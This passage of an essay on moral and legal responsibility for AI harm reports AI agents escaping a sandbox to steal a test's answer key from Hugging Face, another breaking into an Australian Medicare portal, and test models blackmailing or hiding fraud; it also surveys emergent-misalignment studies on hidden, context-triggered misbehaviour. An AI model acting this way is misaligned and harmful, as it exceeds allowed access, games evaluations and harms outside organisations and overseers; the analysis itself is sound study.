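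Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. The effect tended to appear late, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. They could avoid it by stopping training early, while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that the effect is an avoidable result of training for too long. Betley and colleagues had watched a smaller model learn and doubted that stopping early would work. Even if it does, a developer has to know what to look for, and would have less reason to look if the training data seemed harmless.

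Others have reproduced the spread from reward hacking. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites an experiment with open models in which reinforcement learning caused the same spread even when the rewards seemed harmless.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model turns into an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar questions were to the training examples. The more similar the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (the average correlation between distance from the training examples and harmfulness was −0.73). They found no such pattern when they merely instructed a model to play an evil character. When they rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%.

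The choice of test questions could explain part of the classroom result. Standard misalignment questions are unlike requests for teaching materials, so they might miss what the model had learned. Dubiński and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1. Models trained on the classroom examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero with the same note. This suggests that in GPT-4.1 the good purpose had partly confined the bad behaviour to certain contexts rather than preventing it. In GPT-4o the rate with the note was only 0.3%, so the original contrast largely holds for the model in which Betley and colleagues found it.

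Inoculation can hide misalignment in the same way. After training with the "malicious, evil" instruction, GPT-4.1 behaved well without instructions but gave misaligned answers under innocent ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misalignment when models trained on their own replies or on examples that included written reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably had both features, which may be one reason permission worked so well there.

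Still, similarity to the training examples is better at predicting where the bad behaviour will appear than at explaining why it is bad. Learning only to make mistakes might lead a model to recommend the wrong medicine, but it would not readily explain why some of these models praised the Nazis.

Some of the effect may come from training on anything strange. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and music, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. They also rescored one set of answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so small differences between studies mean little. The gap between 20% and zero in the original experiment is harder to dismiss, because the same judge scored both models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that researchers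 who rely on a single rate can mistake lost ability for a change in behaviour.

Even the length of the examples matters. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice. Training it on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure it, and further bad advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the cured model misaligned again, so a developer who relied on the first result would have wrongly thought the model was immune.

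### Bad character and bad intentions

It is not clear that the insecure-code model intends to harm people. Betley and colleagues describe its behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". It recommends expired pills to one user and a hitman to another, and neither suggestion serves a further goal. Under the test that Ward and colleagues proposed, an agent intends a result if guaranteeing that result would remove its reason to act. It is hard to name such a result for this model. If a person behaved like this, we might say that he had a bad character even if we couldn't yet say what he was trying to do.

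Gupta and colleagues warn that researchers often use words such as "intention" without defining them well enough to measure. The same behaviour could come from an ambiguous instruction, from playing a role, from a habit of finishing tasks whatever the consequences, or from a real internal goal. The phrase "perceived intent" is also ambiguous. It refers to how the assistant comes across in the training examples, and a model could learn from that without having any intentions itself.

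The experiments on pleasing the grader are better evidence of a goal, because the models' behaviour changed with what they believed would be rewarded. But changing those beliefs required further training, which may have had other effects. The results also don't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The difference would matter if the model came to believe no grader was watching, because a model that sought approval only as a means would then have no reason to keep behaving well.

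The developer's fault is easier to assess. A company that accidentally rewards cheating does not intend to create a hostile model. Before 2025 it could fairly have said that nobody expected one, but it would now have to explain why it had not checked.

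## The psychopath, the autonomous weapon and agents that do not understand evil

A language model that calls blackmail unethical and then blackmails someone may not understand what it has written. Similarly, some people can recite moral rules without seeming to grasp why anyone should follow them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such people deserve blame, and many of their arguments also apply to machines.

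### Choosing evil without seeing it as evil

A tourist in the Alps picks a flower without knowing that the law protects it. She chooses to pick the flower, but she doesn't choose it as a protected flower. In the same way, an agent can choose an evil means without choosing it as evil.

A planner can do what the principle of double effect forbids without having any moral concepts. The planner that arranged Herbert's death had to predict that the accident would kill him and that the firm would then pay, but it didn't need a concept of murder or wrongness. It still intended his death by Ward and colleagues' test, which depends only on what an agent expects and what it values.

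The planner has to represent the facts that make the act evil. If its model of the factory had contained only a breakdown and a payment, with nobody near the machinery, it would have intended the breakdown but not the death.

People seldom choose something because it is evil. Satan does in *Paradise Lost*, when he says "Evil be thou my good." But a burglar usually wants the jewellery, and would be happy to get it legally. He may know that burglary is wrong without being attracted by its wrongness. A terror bomber who thinks his cause is sacred may not even believe he is doing wrong. If blame required choosing evil for its own sake, hardly anyone would be blameworthy. The serious disagreement is about whether an agent must at least be able to see that an act is wrong to be blamed for it.

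### The psychopath who knows the rules

Psychologists usually measure psychopathy with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which covers traits such as superficial charm, lying, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy or remorse. According to Sinnott-Armstrong's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, psychopaths make up less than 1% of the population but a much larger share of prisoners. Psychopaths have no general difficulty reasoning about means. According to Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, they typically score average or above on intelligence tests, and many are skilled manipulators.

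Researchers have tested what psychopaths understand about morality with a task designed for children. Children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair gave this task to a small group of imprisoned psychopaths, and they did badly. Oddly, they tended to treat school rules like moral ones, saying that breaking any rule was wrong even with permission. Blair suspected that they were trying to seem reformed in the hope of early release.

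In 2012 Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl removed this incentive by telling people that exactly half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. Psychopaths then sorted the acts as well as anyone else. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, thinks this shows less than it seems to, because Blair had asked for the prisoners' own opinions, whereas the 2012 study in effect asked people to predict what most others would say. An anthropologist can predict which acts a community will condemn without condemning them herself. Differences in intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, as one would expect if people were predicting what others would say. Those who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist sorted the acts less accurately.

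Levy concludes that psychopaths may know the rules without moral knowledge about harm, because nobody can know that hurting people is wrong without believing it. He predicts that psychopaths with nothing to gain by lying would deny that some moral rules bind them. He doesn't claim that they lack all moral knowledge. In some studies they scored below normal on questions about harm and fairness but close to normal on authority, loyalty and purity.

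Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators looked for a test that didn't rely on honest answers. They showed prisoners words such as "murder" and measured whether the words automatically triggered a negative response. The responses took less than a second, which makes them hard to fake. Words for moral wrongs triggered a negative response in prisoners low in psychopathy, but little or none in those high in psychopathy. The prisoners high in psychopathy still responded as usual to unpleasant things unconnected with morality.

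Sinnott-Armstrong takes this as strong evidence that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them. The result is suggestive, but a quick reaction is not the same as understanding. A pathologist who reads the word "murder" every day might stop reacting to it and still understand why murder is wrong.

### Cruelty and accountability

Suppose a psychopath can't see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. Gary Watson, an American philosopher, thinks we can still attribute faults to the psychopath. Such a person can reflect on what he is doing and fully endorse causing pain, so his actions show that he is cruel as well as dangerous. But Watson thinks it makes no sense to hold the psychopath accountable, which would mean demanding that he behave decently and resenting it when he doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Watson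 argued that such a demand presupposes that the person can understand it.

Another argument for excusing psychopaths concerns fairness. Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be a sadistic tyrant like his father and is happy to be one. Nobody forces JoJo to torture his subjects. Wolf thought it might still be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing had left him unable to see that his values were bad. If this inability excuses JoJo, it should also excuse someone born with it.

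The American philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). An act is attributable to a person if it expresses his character. He is answerable for it if it reflects his judgment about what there was reason to do, and accountable for it if it shows how much regard he has for others. A person can be responsible in one of these ways without the others, which may explain why people have mixed feelings about psychopaths. Smith (2012) argues in a reply with the same main title that a single kind of responsibility is enough.

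Shoemaker has also argued that psychopaths' lack of emotion makes them insensitive to moral reasons, and that they are therefore not criminally responsible. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, objects that the argument is ambiguous in several places and either shifts between meanings or conflicts with the evidence. For instance, "insensitive to moral reasons" could mean that a psychopath cannot recognise such reasons or that they don't move him. Being unable to recognise them would be a good excuse, but it is hard to establish. Being unmoved by them is a weaker excuse, because many ordinary criminals also recognise moral reasons and ignore them.

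Dana Nelkin goes further than Watson and denies that psychopaths are even cruel. She imagines a creature who enjoys watching other people have fun, and may enjoy causing it, but never acts for their sake. Nelkin says we wouldn't call him kind, and that by the same reasoning a psychopath who enjoys causing pain is not cruel. The psychopath fails to respect people, but to disrespect them he would need some grasp of the respect he owed them. Kimberly Ferzan, who reviewed Nelkin's paper for Jotwell, found this its most compelling argument.

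Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, is not persuaded. He points out that Nelkin's character is seedy, with his beer, cigarettes and car chases. If the character instead loved poetry and opera, and enjoyed sharing them, we might well feel something like gratitude towards him, whether or not we called him kind. Similarly, we can resent a psychopath for treating our pain as if it didn't matter, whether or not we call him cruel.

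Talbert then imagines two people who each knowingly injure you to get something they want. Neither thinks much about whether it is wrong, and only one could have seen that it was, because the other is a psychopath. Both expect the same result and act for the same reasons, so Talbert doubts that only one deserves your resentment.

Levy thinks that psychopaths and ordinary wrongdoers differ in what they intend. A psychopath can intend to harm something that is in fact a person, but Levy argues that he cannot intend to harm it as a person, because he doesn't understand what makes a person's life valuable. Levy relies on evidence that psychopaths have trouble with "mental time travel", the ability to imagine oneself in the past or future. He would therefore treat a psychopath's attack on a person as no worse, in what it expresses, than an ordinary person's attack on an animal. But the ordinary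 wrongdoer in Talbert's example probably wasn't thinking about the value of her victim's life either. If she deserves more blame, it must be because she failed to use an ability that the psychopath lacks. That is a good reason to blame her more, but a weaker reason to excuse him completely.

### What the law requires a defendant to know

In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed the Tories were persecuting him, shot the prime minister's secretary, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. The jury found him not guilty because he was insane. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the judges to explain the law. Under the rule they gave, a defendant who pleads insanity must show that a disease of the mind had so affected his reason that he did not know what he was doing, or did not know that it was wrong.

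A man who strangled his wife in the delusion that he was squeezing a lemon would have this defence. A psychopath who hides his victim's body because he knows that murder is a crime would not have it, even if murder doesn't bother him. English courts have taken "wrong" in the rule to mean against the law, so the defence fails even if he doesn't understand why the law forbids murder.

Many other jurisdictions ask whether the defendant could appreciate, and not merely know, that the act was wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that psychopaths lack this appreciation, at least for serious wrongs such as murder. He would have courts find them not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure institutions designed for treatment. But Ferzan notes that the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, excludes psychopathy from its definition of mental illness. Without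 such an exclusion, defendants could use a long record of remorseless crime as evidence of insanity.

A court can treat responsibility as a matter of degree. In *Moral responsibility in psychopathy*, Ramplin and Ayob contrast the view that psychopaths cannot function as moral agents at all with the view that their impairments only reduce their responsibility. English law allows for reduced responsibility in murder cases, where a defence of diminished responsibility can reduce the conviction to manslaughter.

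### Evil with nobody to blame

Even people who would excuse a psychopath usually think what he did was evil. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders make a similar point about software in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*. Philosophers traditionally distinguished moral evils, such as torture, from natural evils, such as earthquakes. Floridi and Sanders add artificial evil, which comes from things people have made. One of their examples is a monitor that puts a patient at greater risk by restarting during an operation because its software conflicts with another program.

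They define an action as evil if it does, or could do, severe and unnecessary damage to whatever it affects. The definition leaves out the agent's state of mind, so an action can be evil even if nobody deserves blame for it.

Floridi and Sanders partly reject the objection that people are the real source of all artificial evil. They accept it for pollution, which depends directly on what people do, but not for software that regulates itself and learns from experience. They compare the makers of such software to parents, who are not normally to blame for what their children do, and the software to a pet, which can cause many kinds of harm without being morally responsible.

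These comparisons don't fit together well. Grown children relieve their parents of responsibility by becoming responsible themselves, which Floridi and Sanders say the software has not done. Pets never become responsible, and we often blame the owner of a dangerous dog for leaving the gate open. A company that trains a model, tests it and sells access to it has far more control over the model's character than parents have over a child's, so the comparison with a dog's owner seems better.

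In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. It has to be able to respond to its surroundings, change its state without a prompt, and change the rules by which its state changes. They treat morality as a threshold, so an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

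A program might learn how much of a drug to give each patient, with the maximum safe dose as its threshold. If it exceeds the maximum once in a million doses, it counts as evil. This lets a hospital condemn the program without first deciding whether it has a mind, but so would calling it unsafe. "Evil" also seems an odd word for a fault that a better sensor might fix.

### The responsibility gap

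Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. His principle was that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have enough control over it. This works for a machine that follows fixed instructions. If it hurts someone, the maker is at fault if the operator followed the manual, and otherwise the operator is. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can change the rules it follows, so neither the maker nor the operator may be able to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

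Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied the problem to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft makes no mistake about its target. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that killing them will frighten the others. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow argues as follows:

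1. It is wrong to fight with a kind of weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The makers are not responsible if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon chose its own target and his orders did not determine its choice.
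4. The weapon is not responsible, because only something that we can punish is responsible, and we cannot punish something that does not suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the least that people owe their enemies. He argues that killing them without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but distinguishes them from a weapon that regularly leaves nobody responsible.

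For the fourth premise, he considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks and destroying it. These would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a person, and there would be no point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. The adults who send children into battle don't fully control them, because children make their own decisions, but the children don't understand enough to be responsible for whom they kill. He doubts that requiring human approval of every attack would solve the problem of responsibility for long. Combat is becoming too fast for people to decide, and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may be relying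 on an AI to identify hostile aircraft.

### Replies to Sparrow

The comparison with child soldiers suggests a reply. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. His lack of control over the children did not excuse him, because arming them was the crime. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon knowing that it may kill prisoners has likewise been reckless with their lives, even if the weapon chooses the target.

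Sparrow could answer that Lubanga was guilty of using children, not of each killing they committed, and that we owe the enemy someone who is responsible for the deaths themselves. But we hold gunners responsible when a shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks the comparison with artillery fails because autonomous weapons are supposed to be more accurate than shells, so their autonomy must consist in the fact that they could choose otherwise, not just in their unpredictability. He admits that the meaning of this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious", which is a serious weakness because the third premise depends on it.

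The argument is stronger when the commander had every reason to trust the weapon. A general is not guilty of murder if a soldier with an excellent record suddenly shoots a prisoner, but a court can try the soldier. If a weapon with an excellent record does the same, a court may have nobody to try.

The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) denies that the weapons of the near future are autonomous in the relevant sense. It argues that they get their goals from people, so they can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes, and that responsibility belongs to the whole system of people and machines. This closes the responsibility gap in theory, but a court can't imprison a whole system. Floridi, in *Faultless responsibility*, also looks for a way to allocate responsibility across networks of people and programs when it doesn't reduce to individual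 wrongs. That makes good sense for compensation, but it is harder to see how everyone in a network could deserve blame when none of them did anything wrong.

Makers may also bear more blame than Sparrow's second premise suggests. Warning the buyer about a risk does not make it acceptable to sell the product. If a company cannot predict whether its aircraft will bomb prisoners, selling it is already negligent.

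Others think the gap matters less than Sparrow believes. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of some autonomous weapons without relying on the number of lives saved, and argue that responsibility is not the crucial moral question. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as human soldiers would, the people living near the fighting would have good reason to prefer it, even if nobody deserved blame for the deaths it did cause. Sparrow can say that respect for these people requires someone to answer for their deaths, but it would be strange to respect them in a way that made them more likely to die.

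A responsibility gap could still do harm by making people careless. Sparrow points out that if nobody can identify who is responsible for war crimes, nobody can be prosecuted, and armies are then likely to behave worse. Leaders facing Walzer's problem of dirty hands might also find it convenient to give the terrible decision to a machine, much as Wiener suspected when he wrote about firing squads and blank cartridges.

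In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow considers the charge that autonomous weapons are "evil in themselves". He finds that the strongest version of this charge works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the commander kills by means of the robot, whether using it shows disrespect to the enemy depends largely on convention. He still thinks the case is strong enough to justify a ban.

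### Moral understanding in machines

Sparrow assumes that machines will stay too simple to be responsible. In *Sinful AI*, Wilby (2023) argues that an AI could be responsible and even evil. He follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that being responsible means being a suitable participant in practices such as resentment, apology and forgiveness. Young children and sociopaths are both marginal participants in these practices, yet Wilby finds it galling to excuse a sociopath's lack of sympathy as if it were a child's immaturity.

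Wilby's solution is that the amount of sympathy an agent needs depends on the act. It takes a lot of sympathy to help a very sensitive person, so someone who has little may be excused for doing it badly. But it takes hardly any to see that one shouldn't torture an innocent person, so the same excuse fails. He therefore worries most about AI systems that are good at working out means but have only weak empathy, since they would be capable of terrible acts and responsible for them. He thinks a fully autonomous AI would be less dangerous because it would be more integrated into human moral life, although a capable agent might learn to take part in that life for its own purposes, as many psychopaths do.

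Wilby's argument requires the AI to have at least a little sympathy. If it has none, it is a tool, and we can only manage or repair it. He does not explain how to tell weak sympathy from a good imitation, and telling them apart is the main difficulty with language models.

One argument against moral understanding in language models is that nobody can understand why causing pain is wrong without knowing what pain is like. On this view, if a model feels nothing, its values are only a list of weighted items. But people understand many wrongs they could never suffer themselves. A man can see why it is wrong to deny pain relief to a woman in labour. He has felt other pains, so the example weakens the argument without refuting it.

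If understanding is instead an ability, an agent understands why blackmail is wrong when it can explain the reasons, apply them to new cases, recognise exceptions and correct its mistakes. Language models can do much of this. But Levy's anthropologist could do it too, and a language model is first trained to predict what people will write. Talking well about morality is therefore weaker evidence of moral understanding in a model than in a person.

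A model's behaviour is better evidence than what it says. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching a model to explain why it resisted temptation improved its behaviour far more than examples of resistance alone. This suggests that the model's moral vocabulary has some connection with its conduct, and a stronger one than Sinnott-Armstrong finds in psychopaths, but it doesn't show that the model cares about anyone.

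### A machine that can state the rule it breaks

Suppose an AI agent in an office writes that blackmail is wrong and then threatens to reveal a man's affair, as some models did in Anthropic's tests. If it made the threat to frighten him, it chose an evil means, whether or not it understood the word "wrong".

A person who wrote the same thing could not use the M'Naghten rule as a defence, because he would have known what he was doing and that it was wrong. Mythos 5 looks more like the man with the lemon, because it reasoned that its real targets were simulated. But when asked, it could also say that such attacks would harm real people, and nothing like a disease of the mind explains its mistake.

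It is harder to say whether the agent appreciates that blackmail is wrong. It might pass a version of Sinnott-Armstrong's test. Language models learn which words tend to occur together, so the word "murder" would probably make negative words more likely to follow. An automatic reaction like this may be a sign of moral feeling in a person, but in a model it may only reflect how people write about murder.

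We would need some evidence that the agent has a character before we could attribute the threat to it. A model that blackmails in almost every run of a test has at least a stable tendency in that situation. There is less reason to think GPT-5.5 has a character, since it helped to conceal a fraud in one run and exposed it in another. The agent could be answerable in Shoemaker's sense if the reasons it wrote down are the ones that led it to act, but we can't tell that from its writing alone.

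Accountability requires more. The agent can give its victim a fluent apology, but if it has no memory of past conversations, it will start the next one as though nothing had happened. It is difficult to make a moral demand of something that won't remember it, although the demand may still make sense during the conversation.

Watson imagines a creature, Psychlops, that can judge only what tastes good and how to get it. Watson says that if Psychlops eats someone, it is ferocious but not malicious. The planner that killed Herbert is much like Psychlops, but the office agent considered the man's position, recognised a moral objection and set it aside. If its words mean what they would mean from a person, it is more like an ordinary wrongdoer than a psychopath, and by Talbert's argument its victim could reasonably resent it.

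Sparrow would still deny that the agent is responsible. Its developer could retrain or delete it, but neither would be a punishment unless the agent can suffer.

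## The Medicare break-in and laws that require intent

A court cannot put an AI agent on trial, so it doesn't need to decide whether one can suffer or understand wrongdoing. It can try a person or a company, but for most computer crimes the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended the break-in. Australia faced this difficulty in 2026, after an agent that OpenAI was using to research public health spending broke into a government website.

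### Eighty-four days

The agent was an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. At about 4 or 5 am on 19 June (still 18 June in California), it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

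OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

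The government and OpenAI both accept that the agent went beyond the figures anyone can download. The government said the agent had accessed non-public files, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had seen the names of internal files. Neither has found evidence that it saw any patient's records. OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend". According to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), the company later apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks.

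In September the Australian government and OpenAI seemed to disagree about whether the agent had also changed anything. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said it had written files to an internal server, but Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) found no confirmation in OpenAI's public account. OpenAI's email of 10 September, which came out later, said the model had managed to "create and read back a small test file". The agent therefore wrote at least one file, but it is still unclear whether it wrote more.

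It is less clear what happened to three other government systems. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) describes them as potentially compromised. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the agent accessed all three.

Albanese initially said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review, and its *Terms of Reference* included the question of whether current offences and penalties were sufficient. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but held back the report. The report, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government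 arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, criticised the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice but called the company's engagement since then constructive.

OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the incident, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites. When a journalist asked Albanese whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

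### The stolen answer key

OpenAI began its review because some of its agents had attacked outside organisations in July 2026. In the best-known case, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a hacking test in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, they found a way online and concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution to the test. An expert in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* compared the break-in to a student breaking into the teacher's house to steal the answer key.

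Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI again called the behaviour unintended. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and they behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible.

One agent's goal, finding out what a country spends on health, was respectable. The other's, a high score on a test, is worth nothing if the agent stole the answers, because the testers wanted to know whether it could find them itself. But both break-ins played the same role in the agents' plans. If the accounts are accurate, each agent broke in to get information it needed, and would have had no reason to if it already had that information. By Ward and colleagues' test, both break-ins were intended means. If an intrusion counts as a harm, the principle of double effect would permit neither,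 and a slightly better report on health spending would be a poor reason for one anyway.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have had either break-in as a goal. Cory Alpert, a former White House adviser writing in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, warned of hostile acts "committed with nobody having made the decision". The break-ins fit that description, but they followed from decisions by people at OpenAI, who chose to run these models without the usual safeguards and chose how closely to watch them. One of the experts in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) said that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way for institutions to avoid responsibility.

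### Why the Australian offence fits badly

Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, would not say whether OpenAI had committed an offence. But in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), he gave unauthorised access to restricted data, or modification of it, as a relevant example. Under Australia's Criminal Code, which carries a maximum sentence of two years for this offence, the prosecution must prove three things:

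1. The defendant caused unauthorised access to restricted data, or a modification of it.
2. The defendant intended to cause that access or modification.
3. The defendant knew that it was unauthorised.

The easiest element to prove is probably that OpenAI caused the access. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and OpenAI both built and ran the agent. The company could dispute whether the data was "restricted", meaning that an access control system protected it, because the agent got in through a public interface and did not need a password.

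Intention and knowledge are much harder to prove. Hattie explained that an AI agent "has no legal personality", meaning that the law does not treat it as something that can have rights and duties. It therefore cannot have intent or knowledge in the legal sense, however purposeful its behaviour. The prosecutor has to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the intent or knowledge, which Hattie thought would be very difficult if the agent did something its operator had neither directed nor foreseen.

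A company has no mind either, but it is a legal person, and the law has rules for deciding what it intended. Under the Australian Code, a court can attribute an intention to a company that authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly. One way to prove that it did is to show that the company's culture tolerated breaking the law in question. A prosecutor might try this against OpenAI, but a company can be careless in supervising its agents without tolerating computer crime. The case would be much stronger if managers had known before June that their agents were breaking into websites and had let them continue.

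Under American federal law, it is easier to convict a company when a human employee commits the crime than when an AI agent does. A company can be guilty if the employee was doing their job and acted at least partly for the company's benefit, even against its instructions. If a human researcher had broken into the portal to finish a report on health spending, a prosecutor could have attributed that person's intention to the company. When an agent does the same work, there may be no guilty employee whose intention can be attributed to the company.

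One proposed solution is to give AI systems legal personality, so that a court could in principle convict the agent itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, and many AI experts objected. An agent usually owns nothing, so fining it would be pointless unless somebody else had to pay, and its developer could use the agent's legal status to avoid liability. Companies don't feel punishment either, but they have money, and their shareholders don't want to lose it.

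### Almost certain that somebody will suffer

The Australian Code's definition of intention covers more than direct intent. A person also intends a result if they are aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". This is close to oblique intent, and it raises a problem for a company that runs a very large number of agents.

If one run in 100 million leads to a break-in and the company carries out a billion runs, it should expect ten break-ins. If the runs are independent, the chance of no break-ins is about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. The company can be almost certain that its agents will break into somebody's computer, though it doesn't know whose.

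It seems fairer to judge the company's intent by what it knew about the particular run than by its certainty that break-ins would eventually happen. A prosecutor could argue that this certainty shows intent, but a large hospital can be equally sure that one of its doctors will eventually make a fatal mistake, and nobody thinks it intends the patient's death. The risk in any one run was tiny. But a company could say the same about every run, so a different kind of law has to deal with the total risk.

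The hospital also shows why a good end matters. We let it keep operating because it saves far more patients than it kills and tries to prevent mistakes. If it stopped trying, we would blame it for the deaths even though it still didn't intend them.

### Morris and the word "intentionally"

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also requires intent. The leading case on this requirement concerns a program that got out of control.

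In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread by itself from computer to computer. He wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was, and designed the program to interfere as little as possible with the machines it entered. But he badly underestimated how fast it would copy itself, and it crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. A friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

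The law at the time covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and, by doing so, prevented others from using them and caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the loss as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court held that it applied only to the access. Morris had meant his program to enter computers on which he had no account, so the prosecution didn't need to prove that he meant to harm them. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

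Congress has since rewritten this part of the Act to distinguish three ways of causing damage:

- knowingly sending a program or command and intending it to cause damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, whether or not the person could have foreseen them.

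Another provision covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information, even if they damage nothing. If the agents had been people, this provision would seem to fit what they did at Hugging Face most closely.

Under *Morris*, a prosecutor who could show that somebody at OpenAI intended the access would not also have to show that they intended the consequences. But intent to access would be harder to show than it was for Morris. He built his program to enter strangers' computers, even though he didn't choose each one, whereas OpenAI says that entering Hugging Face was not part of its plan. OpenAI's position would be more like Morris's if an employee had told the agents to get the answers from Hugging Face however they could.

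Morris was convicted even though he had a good end in mind. Lawyers usually distinguish intention from motive, so someone who breaks into a computer to expose its weaknesses intends the access just as much as a thief does. A good motive may reduce the sentence. The Australian Code excuses reasonable responses to a sudden or extraordinary emergency, which might cover someone who broke into a hospital's computer to find out what a dying patient was allergic to, but would not cover someone who wanted better statistics.

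### Treating the agent's intention as the company's

A court could avoid some of these difficulties by deciding what the agent intended and attributing that intention to the company, as American courts do with employees. Juries have always had to infer intention from behaviour, so this would not require a new method. If a man tries a locked front door and then climbs in through a window, a jury can conclude that he meant to get in without direct evidence of his thoughts.

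The Medicare agent did something similar when it failed at one government agency and went on to another. An investigator could also rerun the task many times, giving the agent the non-public data at the start. If the agent then left the portal alone, that would be good evidence that it had broken in to get the data. Showing that it knew it had no permission would be harder. Its earlier failure suggests that it had met a barrier, but it might have thought the barrier was a technical fault or part of an exercise, just as Mythos 5 reasoned that real targets were simulated.

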